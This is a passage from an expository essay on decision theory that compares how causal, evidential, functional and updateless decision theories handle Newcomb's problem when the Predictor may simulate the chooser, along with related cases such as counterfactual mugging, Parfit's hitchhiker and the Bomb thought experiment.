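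Twenty years later, Neal worked out the scenario in detail. The Predictor takes very fine measurements of your brain and body. It then simulates you and the room you will deliberate in, faster than real time, and fills the box before you go in. Neal assumes functionalism, the view that having a mind depends on how something works and not on what it is made of. Under this assumption, the simulation is conscious, and its thoughts are just like a real person's. He finds it strange that several writers, including Lewis, described a replica as the ideal way to predict someone without noticing that the chooser might be the replica.

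### The causal calculation

The real person ends up with these amounts:

| | You are real, and the simulation took one box | You are real, and the simulation took both | You are simulated, and the real person will take one box | You are simulated, and the real person will take both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Take only the opaque box** | $1,000,000 | $0 | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 |
| **Take both boxes** | $1,001,000 | $1,000 | $0 | $1,000 |

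Two-boxing is $1,000 better in the first two columns and $1,000,000 worse in the last two, so it no longer dominates. If you think you are equally likely to be real or simulated, one-boxing has a causal advantage of

0.5 × $1,000,000 − 0.5 × $1,000 = $499,500.

The Predictor's reliability, R, doesn't appear in the calculation because the difference in expected payoff between your two acts is the same whatever the other version of you does. This assumes that the Predictor always fills the box according to the simulation's choice, and so errs only when the real person chooses differently. Neal mentions that a careless assistant might also sometimes fill the box wrongly. If that happened 10% of the time, a simulated choice would change the probability of the million by only 80 percentage points, and the advantage of taking one box would fall to $399,500.

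Neal also works out the evidential values. Whichever version you are, the other one will choose as you do with probability R:

- One-boxing: $1,000,000 × R + $500,500 × (1 − R)
- Two-boxing: $1,000 × R + $500,500 × (1 − R)

Under EDT, one-boxing is ahead by $999,000 × R. When R is close to 1, this is about twice the causal figure of $499,500, because EDT also counts what your choice suggests about the other version of you. The two figures are consistent because there are two choosers. If both take one box instead of two, the causal gain is 2 × $499,500, or $999,000.

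Under CDT, one-boxing has the higher expected value whenever your credence that you are simulated is above 1 in 1,001. This threshold is far below one half because the million is so much larger than the thousand.

An FDT agent also takes one box, but because she supposes that the forecast and her act change together. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, point out that a chooser on the simulation view can influence either the prediction or the real act, but never both. If she is real, the opaque box is already full or empty, and taking only that box costs her $1,000. If she is simulated, her choice determines the forecast, but she never receives the money. In either case, she only has to suppose that her own act changes while the other chooser's stays the same, which is the kind of supposition CDT has always involved.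 Unlike an FDT agent, however, this chooser loses her reason to one-box once she is sure that she is real.

### What a simulation wants

All of this assumes that a simulated chooser, who won't get any money herself, cares how much the real person gets. When Aaronson reused his idea in a lecture, *Quantum Computing Since Democritus Lecture 18*, a reader asked what the simulated chooser would find on opening the box, and another suggested that the Predictor might as well end the simulation before then. Neal also expects the simulation to end soon after the choice.

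Suppose that if you were the simulation, you wouldn't care about the real person at all. Your choice could then benefit you only if you were real, so you should choose as if you were. Neal accepts that the usual disagreement between EDT and CDT would then return. But he thinks such indifference would be bizarre, because your thoughts are nearly identical to the real person's and you are never sure that you aren't her. He even doubts that the indifference is coherent. He argues that who you are changes from minute to minute, so if your concern for yourself excluded people very like you, it would also exclude your future self.

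That last step needs more argument. People usually care about their future selves because they expect to live those selves' lives, and a simulation that is about to end can't expect to live the real person's life. This kind of selfishness doesn't seem confused, though it may be unattractive. It also fits the original puzzle, in which you care only about the money you get. Aaronson deals with the point by assuming, in reply to a comment, that even a simulated chooser's goal is to maximize what the real one earns.

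But very little concern for the real person is enough for CDT to recommend taking one box. If you are equally likely to be real or simulated, CDT recommends taking both boxes only if a simulated you would value a dollar for the real person less than a tenth of a cent for yourself.

### Several simulations at once

A Predictor who can't simulate you perfectly might run several simulations, with some randomness in each, and go by the majority. Neal considers three. Suppose that you and each of your simulations take one box with probability p. There is a one-in-four chance that you are real, in which case one-boxing costs $1,000. Otherwise you are simulated, and your choice matters only if the other two simulations disagree with each other, which has probability 2p(1 − p). The advantage of one-boxing is therefore

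0.75 × 2p(1 − p) × $1,000,000 − 0.25 × $1,000.

If every version of you is certain to take one box, the simulations never disagree, the first term is zero, and you would do better to take both. The advantage is zero when p is about 0.99983, which means taking both boxes roughly once in 6,000 times. This probability is stable because two-boxing is better above it and one-boxing is better a little below it. An outside observer would also pick it to maximize the real person's expected winnings, though it beats always one-boxing by only eight cents. Neal cares less about the eight cents than about the principle that if the versions of you do best by sometimes choosing differently, they can't be a single person who necessarily makes one choice.

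The same formula can also favor two-boxing. Suppose you are sure that every version of you will take both boxes. The other two simulations will then agree with each other, so your choice can't change the majority, and two-boxing is $250 better. A causalist who starts out expecting to two-box therefore has no reason to switch, even though the real person will leave with $1,000 instead of about a million. An FDT agent avoids this problem because a different output of her decision function would change all three simulations at once.

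### A Predictor who is right 75% of the time

Cooper and colleagues ask how far the idea extends beyond a near-perfect Predictor. Their first example is a Predictor that is right 75% of the time. It starts by tossing a fair coin. If the coin lands heads, the Predictor fills the box or leaves it empty at random. If it lands tails, the Predictor simulates you and fills the box only if the simulation one-boxes. The box is then full for 75% of one-boxers (half of the 50% who get heads and all of the 50% who get tails) and for 25% of two-boxers.

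The question of how confident you should be that you are simulated has the same structure as the Sleeping Beauty problem. In that problem, experimenters wake someone once if a coin lands heads and twice if it lands tails, making her forget the first waking. When she wakes, she has to say how likely it is that the coin landed heads. "Halfers" answer one half, because she already knew she would wake at least once and has learned nothing new. "Thirders" answer one third, because over many repetitions a third of the wakings follow heads.

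In the same way, someone in front of the boxes might be the real chooser after heads, the real chooser after tails, or the simulated chooser after tails. A halfer gives tails a credence of one half and divides it equally between the two choosers there, so her credence that she is simulated is 1/4. A thirder gives each of the three possibilities 1/3. The causal advantages of one-boxing are:

- Halfer: 1/4 × $1,000,000 − 3/4 × $1,000 = $249,250
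- Thirder: 1/3 × $1,000,000 − 2/3 × $1,000 ≈ $332,667

Thirders and halfers should both take one box, but only because the visible prize is so small. If the transparent box held $400,000 instead, one-boxing would be worth $750,000 and two-boxing $650,000, judged ex ante (before the problem arises). A thirder would still take one box, since a third of $1,000,000 is more than two thirds of $400,000. A halfer would take both, since a quarter of $1,000,000 is less than three quarters of $400,000.

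Thirders agree with the ex ante verdict because they give each position a credence proportional to how often a chooser can be expected to occupy it. There are on average 1.5 choosers here, one after heads and two after tails. With the original $1,000, multiplying the thirder's advantage by 1.5 gives $499,000, which is exactly the ex ante difference between $750,000 and $251,000. Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein proved a general result of this kind in 1997. If the only things that depend on an agent's choice in a Newcomb-like way are exact copies of her, the best ex ante policy is always one that CDT allows when she has thirder credences. (A policy here is just a probability for each act, and CDT allows the ratifiable ones, those that no other act beats once the agent expects to follow them.)

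A Predictor could also be right 75% of the time by always simulating you once and then predicting the simulation's choice three times out of four. Halfers and thirders would then agree that you were equally likely to be real or simulated, and both would take one box even with $400,000 on view. So a halfer's advice can depend on how the Predictor produces its errors, even if its accuracy stays the same. Cooper and colleagues prove that with thirder credences, such details don't affect which policies CDT allows.

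### Which kinds of dependence simulations can reproduce

Suppose you one-box with probability p, and let F(p) be the probability that the Predictor fills the box. For the 75% Predictor, F(p) = 0.25 + 0.5p. Cooper and colleagues ask which functions F a Predictor could produce just by running simulations and observing what each one does.

If the number of simulations is fixed, F has to be a polynomial, a sum of terms such as p², because the chance of any particular set of simulated choices is a product of p's and (1 − p)'s. With only two acts, simulations can produce almost every polynomial that stays between 0 and 1. The exceptions are non-constant polynomials that reach 0 or 1 at some intermediate p. One is F(p) = 4p(1 − p), under which the box is always full for someone who tosses a fair coin and always empty for someone who is sure what she will do. The Predictor would have to leave the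 box empty whenever every simulation took both boxes. But a coin-tosser's simulations will occasionally all take both boxes too, so her box would sometimes be empty when F requires it to be full.

Other functions need an approximation. If F is continuous, so that a small change in p never makes it jump, enough simulations can approximate it as closely as you like, and the best policies for the approximations approach the best policies for the real problem. If F is also differentiable, meaning that it has a definite slope everywhere, Cooper and colleagues don't need literal simulations. They give the agent some credence that she is each of the things that depend on her policy, with more credence for those that respond more sharply to small changes in it. CDT then always allows the best ex ante policy.

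However, CDT may allow worse policies too. One of their examples is a prisoner's dilemma between Dorothea and her twin, Theodora. Theodora decides twice, forgetting the first decision, and counts as cooperating only if she cooperates both times. Dorothea gets 3 if both cooperate, 2 if neither does, 5 if only Theodora does and 0 if only Dorothea does. If Dorothea cooperates with probability p, she thinks Theodora will cooperate each time with probability 1/6 + 2p² − (4/3)p³. This formula would result if Theodora ran three simulations of Dorothea for each decision, followed the majority with probability 5/6, and otherwise did the opposite. There would then be six simulated Dorotheas and one real one, so Dorothea's credence that she is simulated would be 6/7.

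CDT then allows three policies:

| Dorothea's probability of cooperating | Ex ante value to her |
|---|---|
| 0 | 2.08 |
| about 0.36 | 1.68 |
| about 0.88 | 2.19 |

The last is the best policy available, but the middle one is the worst. Cooper and colleagues show why this can happen. CDT rejects a policy only if a small shift toward some act would improve it, and a small shift makes almost no difference at the bottom of a curve, just as at the top. If Dorothea adjusts her inclinations gradually, as Skyrms's agents do, she won't stay at 0.36. But she will reach 0.88 only if she starts above 0.36, and if she starts below it, she will end up never cooperating. The theorem therefore shows only that CDT permits her to follow the best policy, not that CDT requires it.

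A causalist might also question the target. Cooper and colleagues judge a policy by its ex ante value as EDT defines it, conditional on the agent following that policy. If a Predictor based its forecast on your DNA at birth, then by CDT's standards the best plan at any later time would be to take both boxes, because the plan couldn't affect the forecast.

### Poisoned wine

The method fails when F jumps. In Cooper and colleagues' example, someone gives you a bottle of wine. The Predictor poisoned the wine yesterday if it foresaw any chance at all that you would drink. Drinking good wine is worth 1 to you, not drinking is worth 0, and drinking poison is worth −100. The best policy is clearly never to drink.

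Suppose you expect to follow it. If you are the real chooser, the wine must be safe, so you would gain by drinking it. If you are somehow part of the forecast, your choice makes no difference, because you expect the real chooser to leave the wine alone whether or not it contains poison. So if you give any credence to being real, drinking looks better, and you can't settle on the best policy if you follow CDT. Cooper and colleagues prove that this happens under any theory of self-locating belief that meets two modest conditions. For any exact copy of you that exists, the theory must assign some credence to your being that copy and your acts making a difference to what it does. It must also assign no credence to your being in a situation that can't arise.

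The forecast depends on the agent's whole policy, but a causalist considers only what one act at one point would change. If someone was never going to drink, a single drink doesn't change yesterday's forecast. An agent who evaluates whole policies compares never drinking with sometimes drinking, and doesn't drink the wine.

Something similar happens if the copies can't randomize independently. In another of their examples, you may pay $1 for one of two boxes, and the Predictor has put $3 in whichever box your simulation didn't take. If the simulation took neither box, the Predictor chose one at random. If you and the simulation can toss separate coins, you should each pick a box at random, which gains 50 cents on average. If your coins always land the same way, you can never win and should refuse to play. But CDT doesn't let you settle on refusing. If you are real, paying for the box the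 simulation was less likely to take looks profitable, and if you are simulated, your choice makes no difference because you expect the real chooser to refuse.

### Predictors who do not simulate

The simulation view applies most directly when the Predictor runs a simulation, which it may not need to do. One of Aaronson's first commenters objected that a Predictor has to forecast only which boxes you take, and that this might depend on a small part of your brain. Aaronson replied that you *could* base the choice on any feeling or childhood memory you liked, so whoever can predict the choice must be able to predict the rest. Another reader answered that people have limited mental powers and can't base a decision on just anything. Aaronson's reply doesn't seem to hold for every chooser. Predicting the one who counted letters may require a simulation, but predicting someone who has defended two-boxing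 in print for thirty years probably doesn't.

The first commenter also noticed that Aaronson's argument might fail if it became famous. The Predictor could then check whether you had read and agreed with it. If you had, the Predictor could forecast one-boxing without simulating anyone, and you could be sure that you were real. On Aaronson's view, that removes the reason to take only one box.

Neal's answer depends on how accurate the Predictor is. He thinks that a Predictor could do fairly well by sorting people into categories, and that you should then take both boxes. But to be right 99.99% of the time, it would have to account for accidents such as whether a memory comes to mind or a pencil breaks, and he thinks only a simulation could do that. On his view, one-boxing seems so attractive when the Predictor is nearly perfect because it is then the right choice, even under CDT.

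But he assumes that you know which method the Predictor uses, and sets aside the case in which you only suspect a simulation. A causalist can't easily do the same. Suppose she is 99% sure that the Predictor uses categories and thinks there is a 1% chance that it uses a simulation. If she is a halfer, her credence that she is simulated is 0.5%, and one-boxing has a causal advantage of 0.005 × $1,000,000 − 0.995 × $1,000 = $4,005. She would take both boxes only if she put the chance of a simulation below about 0.2%. She probably can with present technology, but her choice then depends on how confident she is about that technology.

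The simulation might not be conscious. In that case, if you know that you are conscious, you know that you aren't the simulation, and Neal thinks you should treat its forecast like one based on categories. Which boxes you should take would therefore depend on an unsolved problem in the philosophy of mind. Aaronson avoids this problem by counting anything that predicts you as you. Cooper and colleagues suggest a reason to agree with him. Whether you should identify with something may depend only on how it behaves or functions, in which case you might be an entity in the Predictor's mind even if the Predictor runs no simulation.

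For any one problem, infinitely many assignments of credence about whether you are a simulation satisfy the theorems of Cooper and colleagues. For example, you can always add a simulation that the Predictor ignores, which makes you more likely to be simulated but makes your choice less likely to affect the prediction if you are. But if no simulations exist and many different credences would work equally well, the credences look more like weights chosen to make CDT agree with the ex ante verdict than opinions about who you are.

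### How good must the copy be?

Under the no-cloning theorem of quantum physics, nobody can make a perfect copy of an unknown physical state. Aaronson raised this difficulty himself in his replies to comments. He pointed out that the Predictor doesn't have to know what you will do, only how likely you are to do it. If you will take one box with probability p, it can fill the box with the same probability. Your expected winnings are then $1,000,000 × p + $1,000 × (1 − p), which is highest when you are certain to take one box. But he conceded that the Predictor might be unable to learn the state of your brain even to find this probability. The forum post *Scott Aaronson on free will* reports that he made the difficulty central to a later essay, suggesting that physics forbids perfect copies of people but not of people uploaded to a computer.

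Neal accepts that a perfect simulation of a person is impossible. He says the important question is whether thinking depends only on fairly coarse features of the brain, which a Predictor could measure without disturbing you, and nobody knows the answer. He guesses that the Predictor could in principle create a conscious being very like you, but that for some people this being would quite often choose differently from them.

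This would lower R, but it would weaken the argument for one-boxing less than one might expect, because the $499,500 doesn't depend on R. To persuade a causalist, the argument requires a simulation good enough to leave her unsure whether she is the copy, and an imperfect one may do that. The argument would fail for her only if the copy were so crude that she could tell from her own experience that she wasn't it.

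The limit on copying doesn't apply to an artificial intelligence running on an ordinary digital computer in an artificial environment, because a Predictor could duplicate it exactly and predict its choice perfectly. Neal doesn't assume that such a chooser should decide as a human should, partly because it is unclear whether two identical runs of one program would be two conscious beings or one.

### Is it still Newcomb's problem?

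A chooser who might be simulated can't be sure that the Predictor has already acted, because if she is the simulation, the Predictor will act only after she chooses. Neal's conditions for a Newcomb problem require the chooser to know how the game works, and he admits that uncertainty about who she is could violate this condition. If it does, he would say that Newcomb's problem with a nearly perfect Predictor is impossible; otherwise, he would say that she should take one box. He is content with either answer, since CDT gives the right advice in both cases.

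An evidentialist may object that this changes the problem, because she was asked about a past that nobody can affect and the causalist gets the million by treating it as something she might still affect. The obvious response is to add a rule that the chooser knows she is real. But that rule is hard to reconcile with a Predictor that relies on simulation, which can forecast causalists accurately only if they are unsure whether they are simulated. If they could tell, and cared about the real person's money, they would take one box as simulations and both boxes as real people. The Predictor would then be wrong about them every time, and they would all leave with $1,001,000.

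The rule is harmless where no simulation is involved. Cooper and colleagues mention twins in a prisoner's dilemma who wear different-colored shoes. Each can look down and see which twin she is, but her choice is still evidence about her sister's. A causalist who takes the shoes as proof of who she is will still confess, while an FDT agent may stay silent because her twin runs the same decision procedure.

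When a Predictor simulates its choosers, EDT and CDT both recommend taking one box, so the case can't show which of them is correct. Neal thinks the strong intuition for one-boxing with a nearly perfect Predictor therefore supports CDT as much as EDT, which weakens the argument for EDT. But this requires the people who have that intuition to be imagining a simulation, at least implicitly. Many of them seem to be thinking only of the Predictor's record, and would take one box just as readily if they knew they were real.

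## The view that one should choose a policy and not a single act

On the policy view, an agent should follow the policy that looked best before she observed anything. A policy is a plan that assigns an act to each thing she might observe. Before the Predictor examined her, she would have wanted to be a person who takes one box, so defenders of this view think she should act like one now. Unlike the simulation view's reason for taking one box, this reason still applies to someone who knows that she is the real chooser.

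### From binding oneself to acting as if bound

Few causalists dispute that you should commit yourself to one-boxing if you get the chance before the prediction, and Schwarz, in *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem*, calls this uncontroversial. By committing he means what Arntzenius, Elga and John Hawthorne called binding in 2004, which is making it certain that you will later carry out a plan whatever you then think best. But he adds that someone who has bound herself no longer decides anything when she reaches the boxes, and just executes the plan like an automaton. He can therefore accept that a rational agent might end up with one box while denying that anyone could rationally decide to take just one.

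In 1986 David Gauthier proposed judging acts by the dispositions they express. He held that a disposition to choose is rational if someone who has it can expect to do at least as well as she would with any other. One-boxing is rational by that test, because people disposed to one-box can expect to leave much richer than people disposed to two-box. Critics reply that a useful disposition can produce foolish acts. For example, someone may benefit from a reputation for a terrible temper even though some of her outbursts are foolish.

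*Binding and Its Consequences* (Meacham 2010) reaches a similar rule from a puzzle that involves no predictor. Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces, each half the size of the one before, and offers them to Eve faster and faster, finishing within two minutes. The whole apple is worth 1 to her. If she accepts infinitely many pieces, she will be expelled from Eden, which is worth −10. Any single piece is worth taking, because one more piece never turns a finite number into an infinite one. So Eve takes every piece and ends up with −9, although she could have had 0 by refusing them all.

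Arntzenius and his coauthors blamed Eve's inability to bind herself and not the decision theory she follows. Meacham thinks this changes the subject. It amounts to saying that Eve would have done well in some other situation, where she had more options. Besides, there are rules that would keep her in Eden without any binding. His own example, cohesive decision theory, is to do what you would have bound yourself to do. In its evidential version, the value of a policy C is:

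Value of C = Σ P₀(w | C) × U₀(w)

Here w stands for each way the world might be, and P₀ and U₀ are the agent's *initial* credences and utilities. A causal version uses the probability that w would have if the agent were to follow C. She works out which policy has the highest value and does what it assigns to her present situation. This requires no special willpower, and she need never have made a plan. Since a policy can assign different acts to different situations, what she has learned can affect what she does, but she doesn't use it to choose between policies.

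Adopting this rule doesn't guarantee one-boxing. If the Predictor made the forecast before the agent was born, as in a case of Meacham's, an evidentialist would have bound herself to take one box and a causalist to take both. Meacham also accepts an awkward consequence of the rule. Suppose an alcoholic enjoys the atmosphere at her local bar but will probably start drinking if she goes. The best policy is to go and not drink, so under the rule she should go, even though she doesn't expect to follow the rest of the policy.

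### An agent as a program that the world calls

Wei Dai came to the idea by asking how one should program an agent. In *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009), he invites the reader to imagine being the decision algorithm of an AI. The algorithm is a program, S. It receives an input, X, containing all its memories and sensory data, and returns an output, Y, which is its decision. A possible world is also a program, one that calls S wherever the agent has to decide something. The procedure, which became known as updateless decision theory (UDT), goes like this:

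1. Start with a list of the world programs that the agent cares about, and a utility function over the ways they might run.
2. On receiving X, consider each possible output Y in turn.
3. Estimate how all the programs on the list would run if S answered X with Y. This includes any program in which a Predictor works out what S would do.
4. Return the output with the highest expected utility.

An ordinary agent uses X to update her beliefs, discarding every world in which she wouldn't have received X. Dai's agent instead keeps every world at its original weight, so a world where it never receives X still affects its choice if something there depends on how it *would* answer X. For the estimates in the third step, Dai relied on a "mathematical intuition" that he left undefined, so UDT has much the same unsolved problem as FDT.

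An agent that doesn't update on its observations can still respond to evidence. In one of Dai's examples, an urn holds five red and five white balls. Before each draw, the agent must state the probability that the next ball is red, and it loses points for inaccuracy. If the first ball was red, the best answer for the second is 4/9, and Dai's agent gives it. Its answer to the input "one red ball so far" affects its score only in runs where the first ball was red, and in those runs four of the remaining nine balls are red. The agent departs from ordinary updating only when its answer to an input also has effects in worlds where it never receives that input.

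### Counterfactual mugging

Vladimir Nesov had described such a case a few months earlier, in *Counterfactual Mugging*. In Dai's version, you have $100 and the Predictor tosses a fair coin. On heads, it asks you for the $100. On tails, it gives you $10,000, but only if it predicts that you would have paid on heads. The coin has landed heads. The Predictor truthfully explains all this and asks for the money, and you will never play again.

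| | Heads | Tails | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Pay when asked** | $0 | $10,100 | $5,050 |
| **Refuse when asked** | $100 | $100 | $100 |

Someone who updates on having seen heads compares paying nothing with paying $100 and refuses. Dai's agent compares the average payoffs over heads and tails, and pays. Paying has the higher average even if the forecast isn't very good, as long as paying raises the chance of a favorable forecast by more than one percentage point, because one percent of $10,000 is $100.

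EDT and CDT agents both refuse to pay once they have seen the coin, though both would have agreed to the deal if asked early enough. *Updateless Decision Theory*, a reference page on the forum LessWrong, explains how early. Suppose the Predictor scans you, then tosses the coin, then shows it to you. A CDT agent would commit to paying before the scan but not after it, when her commitment can no longer affect the forecast. An EDT agent would commit at any time until she sees the coin, since her commitment is still evidence of what the scan revealed. (Either might pay if she thought she could be the Predictor's simulation.) A UDT agent pays without a prior commitment.

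Nesov stipulates that the coin is deterministic, so virtually every version of you sees the same result. This rules out paying for the sake of another version of you who, on some interpretation of quantum mechanics, saw tails and got $10,000. Paying therefore benefits nobody who exists. The only reason to pay is that paying belongs to the policy that looked best beforehand, and people who don't already find that reason compelling are unlikely to be persuaded by the policy's expected gain.

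### Choosing the whole mapping at once

In February 2010 Dai found a mistake in his procedure. Suppose the Predictor copies you and gives one copy the number 1 and the other the number 2. The copies can't talk, and each picks A or B. Each gets $10 if they pick differently and nothing if they pick the same.

This should be easy because the copies have different numbers, but the original procedure, now called UDT1, takes one input at a time. Copy 1 asks what follows if it answers "A". If it concludes that copy 2 would also answer "A", then by symmetry the two answers will match whatever copy 1 does, and both options look worthless. If it concludes that copy 2 would answer "B", both options look equally good, so copy 1 may as well answer "A". Copy 2 reasons the same way and also answers "A".

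Dai's correction, UDT1.1, evaluates complete mappings from inputs to outputs. Here there are four, and two of them give the copies different answers. Both copies run the same calculation, settle on the same mapping, and then each looks up the answer for its own number. The formulas that McAllister, in *Wei Dai’s Updateless Decision Theory*, gives for the two versions are easy to compare:

UDT1 value of output Y on input X = Σ M(X, Y, E) × U(E)

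UDT1.1 value of mapping f = Σ M(f, E) × U(E)

E is a full account of how all the world programs run, and U(E) is its utility. M is the probability that the agent's mathematical intuition assigns to E, supposing that the agent answers X with Y or, in UDT1.1, follows the whole mapping f. The second formula does not contain X, so the agent can find the best mapping before it receives any input and then only has to apply it.

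### Transparent boxes and Parfit's hitchhiker

In the original Newcomb problem, EDT and UDT agree because the chooser cannot see what the Predictor did. Gibbard and Harper changed this by making both boxes transparent. An agent in their version might resolve to take one box if the million is missing and both if it is there, which would make any forecast about her wrong. Meacham excludes such agents from the game. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023) has the Predictor forecast only what the agent would do on seeing the million, and supply the million only if she would then take one box.

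If the Predictor is right 99% of the time, the four possible policies have these average payoffs:

| If she sees the million | If she sees an empty box | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| One box | Both boxes | $990,010 |
| One box | One box | $990,000 |
| Both boxes | Both boxes | $11,000 |
| Both boxes | One box | $10,010 |

An EDT agent who sees the million is certain it is there whichever act she considers, so she compares $1,001,000 with $1,000,000 and takes both boxes. She also takes both if she sees an empty box. In the original problem her choice would have been evidence about the contents, but here she can already see them. Like a CDT agent, she therefore follows a policy worth $11,000 on average. A UDT agent compares the policies before looking and follows the one worth $990,010, which means taking only the million when she sees it and leaving the visible $1,000.

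Parfit's hitchhiker, named after the philosopher Derek Parfit, has the same structure, and more people tend to accept UDT's answer to it. You are dying in the desert with no cash. A driver who reads people very well will take you to the city only if he foresees that you will pay him $1,000 once you get there. He has no way to make you pay. Under both EDT and CDT, you should keep your money when you reach a cash machine in the city, because you have already been rescued and paying can't make that any more certain.

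Suppose your life is worth $1,000,000 to you and the driver is right 99% of the time. A policy of paying is worth 0.99 × $999,000 = $989,010, and a policy of not paying is worth 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $10,000, so UDT recommends paying. But the case supports UDT less than it seems to, because most of us would pay the driver out of gratitude or because we had promised. Your reaction to the case is evidence about decision theory only if you imagine caring about neither.

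### Separating policies from kinds of dependence

FDT also recommends taking one box when both are transparent, which raises the question of how much of its advice comes from subjunctive dependence and how much from ignoring observations. MacDermott and colleagues answer it with causal graphs that have one node for the agent's decision and another for her decision rule. The rule influences the decision, and it also influences the forecast. A theory that updates evaluates decisions in light of what the agent has seen. An updateless theory evaluates rules and leaves the observations out. Either kind can calculate expected utility by conditioning, as EDT does, by tracing physical causes, as CDT does, or by tracing what depends on a computation, as FDT does. This makes six theories:

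| | Newcomb's problem | Transparent boxes | Prisoner's dilemma with a twin |
|---|---|---|---|
| **EDT** | One box | Both | Stay silent |
| **CDT** | Both | Both | Confess |
| **FDT with updating** | One box | Both | Stay silent |
| **Updateless EDT** | One box | One box | Stay silent |
| **Updateless CDT** | One box | One box | Confess |
| **FDT** | One box | One box | Stay silent |

When both boxes are transparent, every theory that updates on what the agent sees recommends taking both, and every updateless theory recommends taking one. FDT recommends one box here because it is updateless, and a CDT agent who chose between rules without updating would also take one. Whether a theory counts only causal dependence matters in the twin prisoner's dilemma, where one prisoner's rule doesn't physically cause the other's.

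Updateless CDT takes one box only because the causal graph has an arrow from the agent's rule to the forecast. The arrow is reasonable if the Predictor examined the agent and learned her rule. It is harder to justify for Meacham's Predictor, who made the forecast before the agent was born.

The graphs also show what each theory requires an agent to know. She could learn what updateless EDT requires by observing how people with different rules fare, and what updateless CDT requires from an experiment that assigns rules to people at random. FDT requires her to know how the world would differ if a computation had a different output, and MacDermott and colleagues can't say, even in principle, what experiment would reveal this. They conclude that updateless EDT is probably an adequate substitute for FDT, since the two seem to disagree only about problems such as the smoking lesion, which may not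 be well defined.

### Acting against what one can see

Schwarz's main complaint in *On Functional Decision Theory* is about people who already know which situation they are in. Suppose you have committed an indiscretion that would ruin you if exposed, and a blackmailer will keep quiet for $1. He is extremely good, though not infallible, at picking victims who will pay, and you know that nothing like this will happen to you again. An FDT agent refuses, because people who would refuse are rarely blackmailed. Schwarz calls this advice insane because you are already being blackmailed, so avoiding blackmail isn't one of your options.

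He admits that neither side can prove its case from neutral premises, but he offers an explanation of why refusing can seem wise. Someone with enough pride might prefer ruin to giving in, and blackmailers would avoid her too, even if she followed CDT. This probably explains much of the everyday appeal of standing firm, but it doesn't settle the dispute, which is about someone who has no such pride and only wants to avoid ruin.

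In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, William MacAskill holds that when you are certain what each option will give you, you should take the one that gives you most, and that any plausible theory must respect this. He presents a case with higher stakes, called Bomb, in which you must take one of two open boxes. Left contains a live bomb, and if you take it you will burn slowly to death. Right is empty but costs $100. A long-dead Predictor simulated you and put the bomb in Left only if it forecast that you would take Right. It makes one mistake in a trillion trillion forecasts. You are the last person in the universe, so nobody else will ever learn what you did.

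Under FDT and UDT, you should take Left. Judged in advance, a policy of taking Right costs you $100 almost every time, while a policy of taking Left costs nothing unless the Predictor makes a mistake. Even if you would pay $10 million to avoid burning to death, a one-in-a-trillion-trillion chance of it has an expected cost of far less than a cent. Taking Right would be the better policy only if you valued avoiding that death at more than a hundred trillion trillion dollars.

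*Critiques of FDT Often Stem From Confusion About Newcomblike Problems* (2025) defends FDT against the bomb case by arguing that your decision procedure determines both your choice and the forecast. People who would take Left are therefore almost never in this position. Other defenders compare someone who takes Left and burns to a gambler who made a good bet and lost it against odds of a trillion trillion to one. The comparison fails to reassure many people because the person looking at the bomb can still walk away for $100, while a gambler who has lost can't get his stake back.

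A better reply is that UDT's recommendation depends on what the simulated chooser sees. Suppose the Predictor simulates you looking at an empty Left box. You could adopt the policy of taking Left if it is empty and Right if it contains a bomb. The simulation takes Left, so the Predictor leaves out the bomb, and you take Left for free. In the one case in a trillion trillion where something goes wrong, you see the bomb and pay $100. This policy beats the others, so UDT recommends taking Right when you see a bomb. The objection works only if the simulated chooser sees the bomb too. MacAskill can stipulate that it does, and then UDT's defenders have to accept that you should take Left and burn.

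### Which prior should the agent act from?

A policy has a value only relative to some set of beliefs. *Counterfactual Mugging v. Subjective Probability* asks where the probability of one half in the calculation comes from. The coin has already landed, so its result is no longer a matter of chance, and you had no opinion about the Predictor's game before it turned up. One half seems to be the probability you would assign after hearing the rules but before learning the result, and the story may not include such a moment.

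Meacham considers several ways to choose the initial credences in his formula. One is to use the first credences the agent ever had, but he sees no reason to favor these over her latest ones. He prefers the credences she ought to have if she had no evidence, or those an ideal person in her position would start with. It is far from clear that such credences exist. If they do, they cover every predictor she might conceivably meet, including some who punish the policies that Dai and Nesov had in mind.

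Schwarz describes one of these, in a case he calls Newcomb's Revenge. A demon fills the opaque box only if she has worked out that you would take both boxes in the original Newcomb problem. Everyone should take both of the demon's boxes. Doing so gets committed one-boxers $1,000 and committed two-boxers $1,001,000. Suppose you are equally likely to face the demon and the ordinary Predictor, and neither makes mistakes. One-boxers then get $500,500 on average and two-boxers $501,000. Schwarz sees no way to tell, without more information about the world, which of them you are more likely to meet.

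A reader of *Counterfactual Mugging* had proposed something similar in reply to Nesov. "No-mega" gives you $10,000 if you would have refused to pay in Nesov's game, and nothing otherwise. Let p be the probability that you meet No-mega instead of Nesov's Predictor. A policy of paying has an expected value of $4,950 × (1 − p), and a policy of refusing has an expected value of $10,000 × p, so you should pay only if p is below about 0.33. Some readers answered that once you have met Nesov's Predictor, No-mega is no longer worth considering. An agent who updates on that meeting can give this answer, but a UDT agent has to keep using her original p, so she pays only if predictors like Nesov's seemed likely enough before the meeting.

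One of Schwarz's readers pointed out that people often reward others they judge trustworthy, while hardly anyone rewards a disposition to grab, so predictors who reward trustworthiness are probably more likely than predictors who reward grabbing. But this is evidence about the world, so someone who begins with no evidence can't use it to choose a policy. If she begins with ordinary human knowledge, she has already updated on a great deal, and she needs a reason to stop updating just before the coin lands.

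The weights can be interpreted differently in Dai's framework. His agent starts with preferences over all the world programs at once, and he says that probabilities are one way to represent these preferences when what she wants in one program doesn't depend on what happens in another. We can then read the one half as how much she cares about the world where the coin landed tails. Someone who cares only about the world she finds herself in gives the tails world no weight and keeps her $100. On this reading, whether to pay the Predictor depends partly on what the agent values, and there may be no general answer.

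UDT faces a further difficulty if the Predictor uses a distant digit of pi instead of a coin. Paying looks good only to an agent who doesn't yet know the digit. An agent using UDT with a prior that already contained all of mathematics would never pay, so UDT also needs a standpoint from which she is ignorant of some necessary truths, and there is no settled way to choose it.

### When everyone chooses a policy

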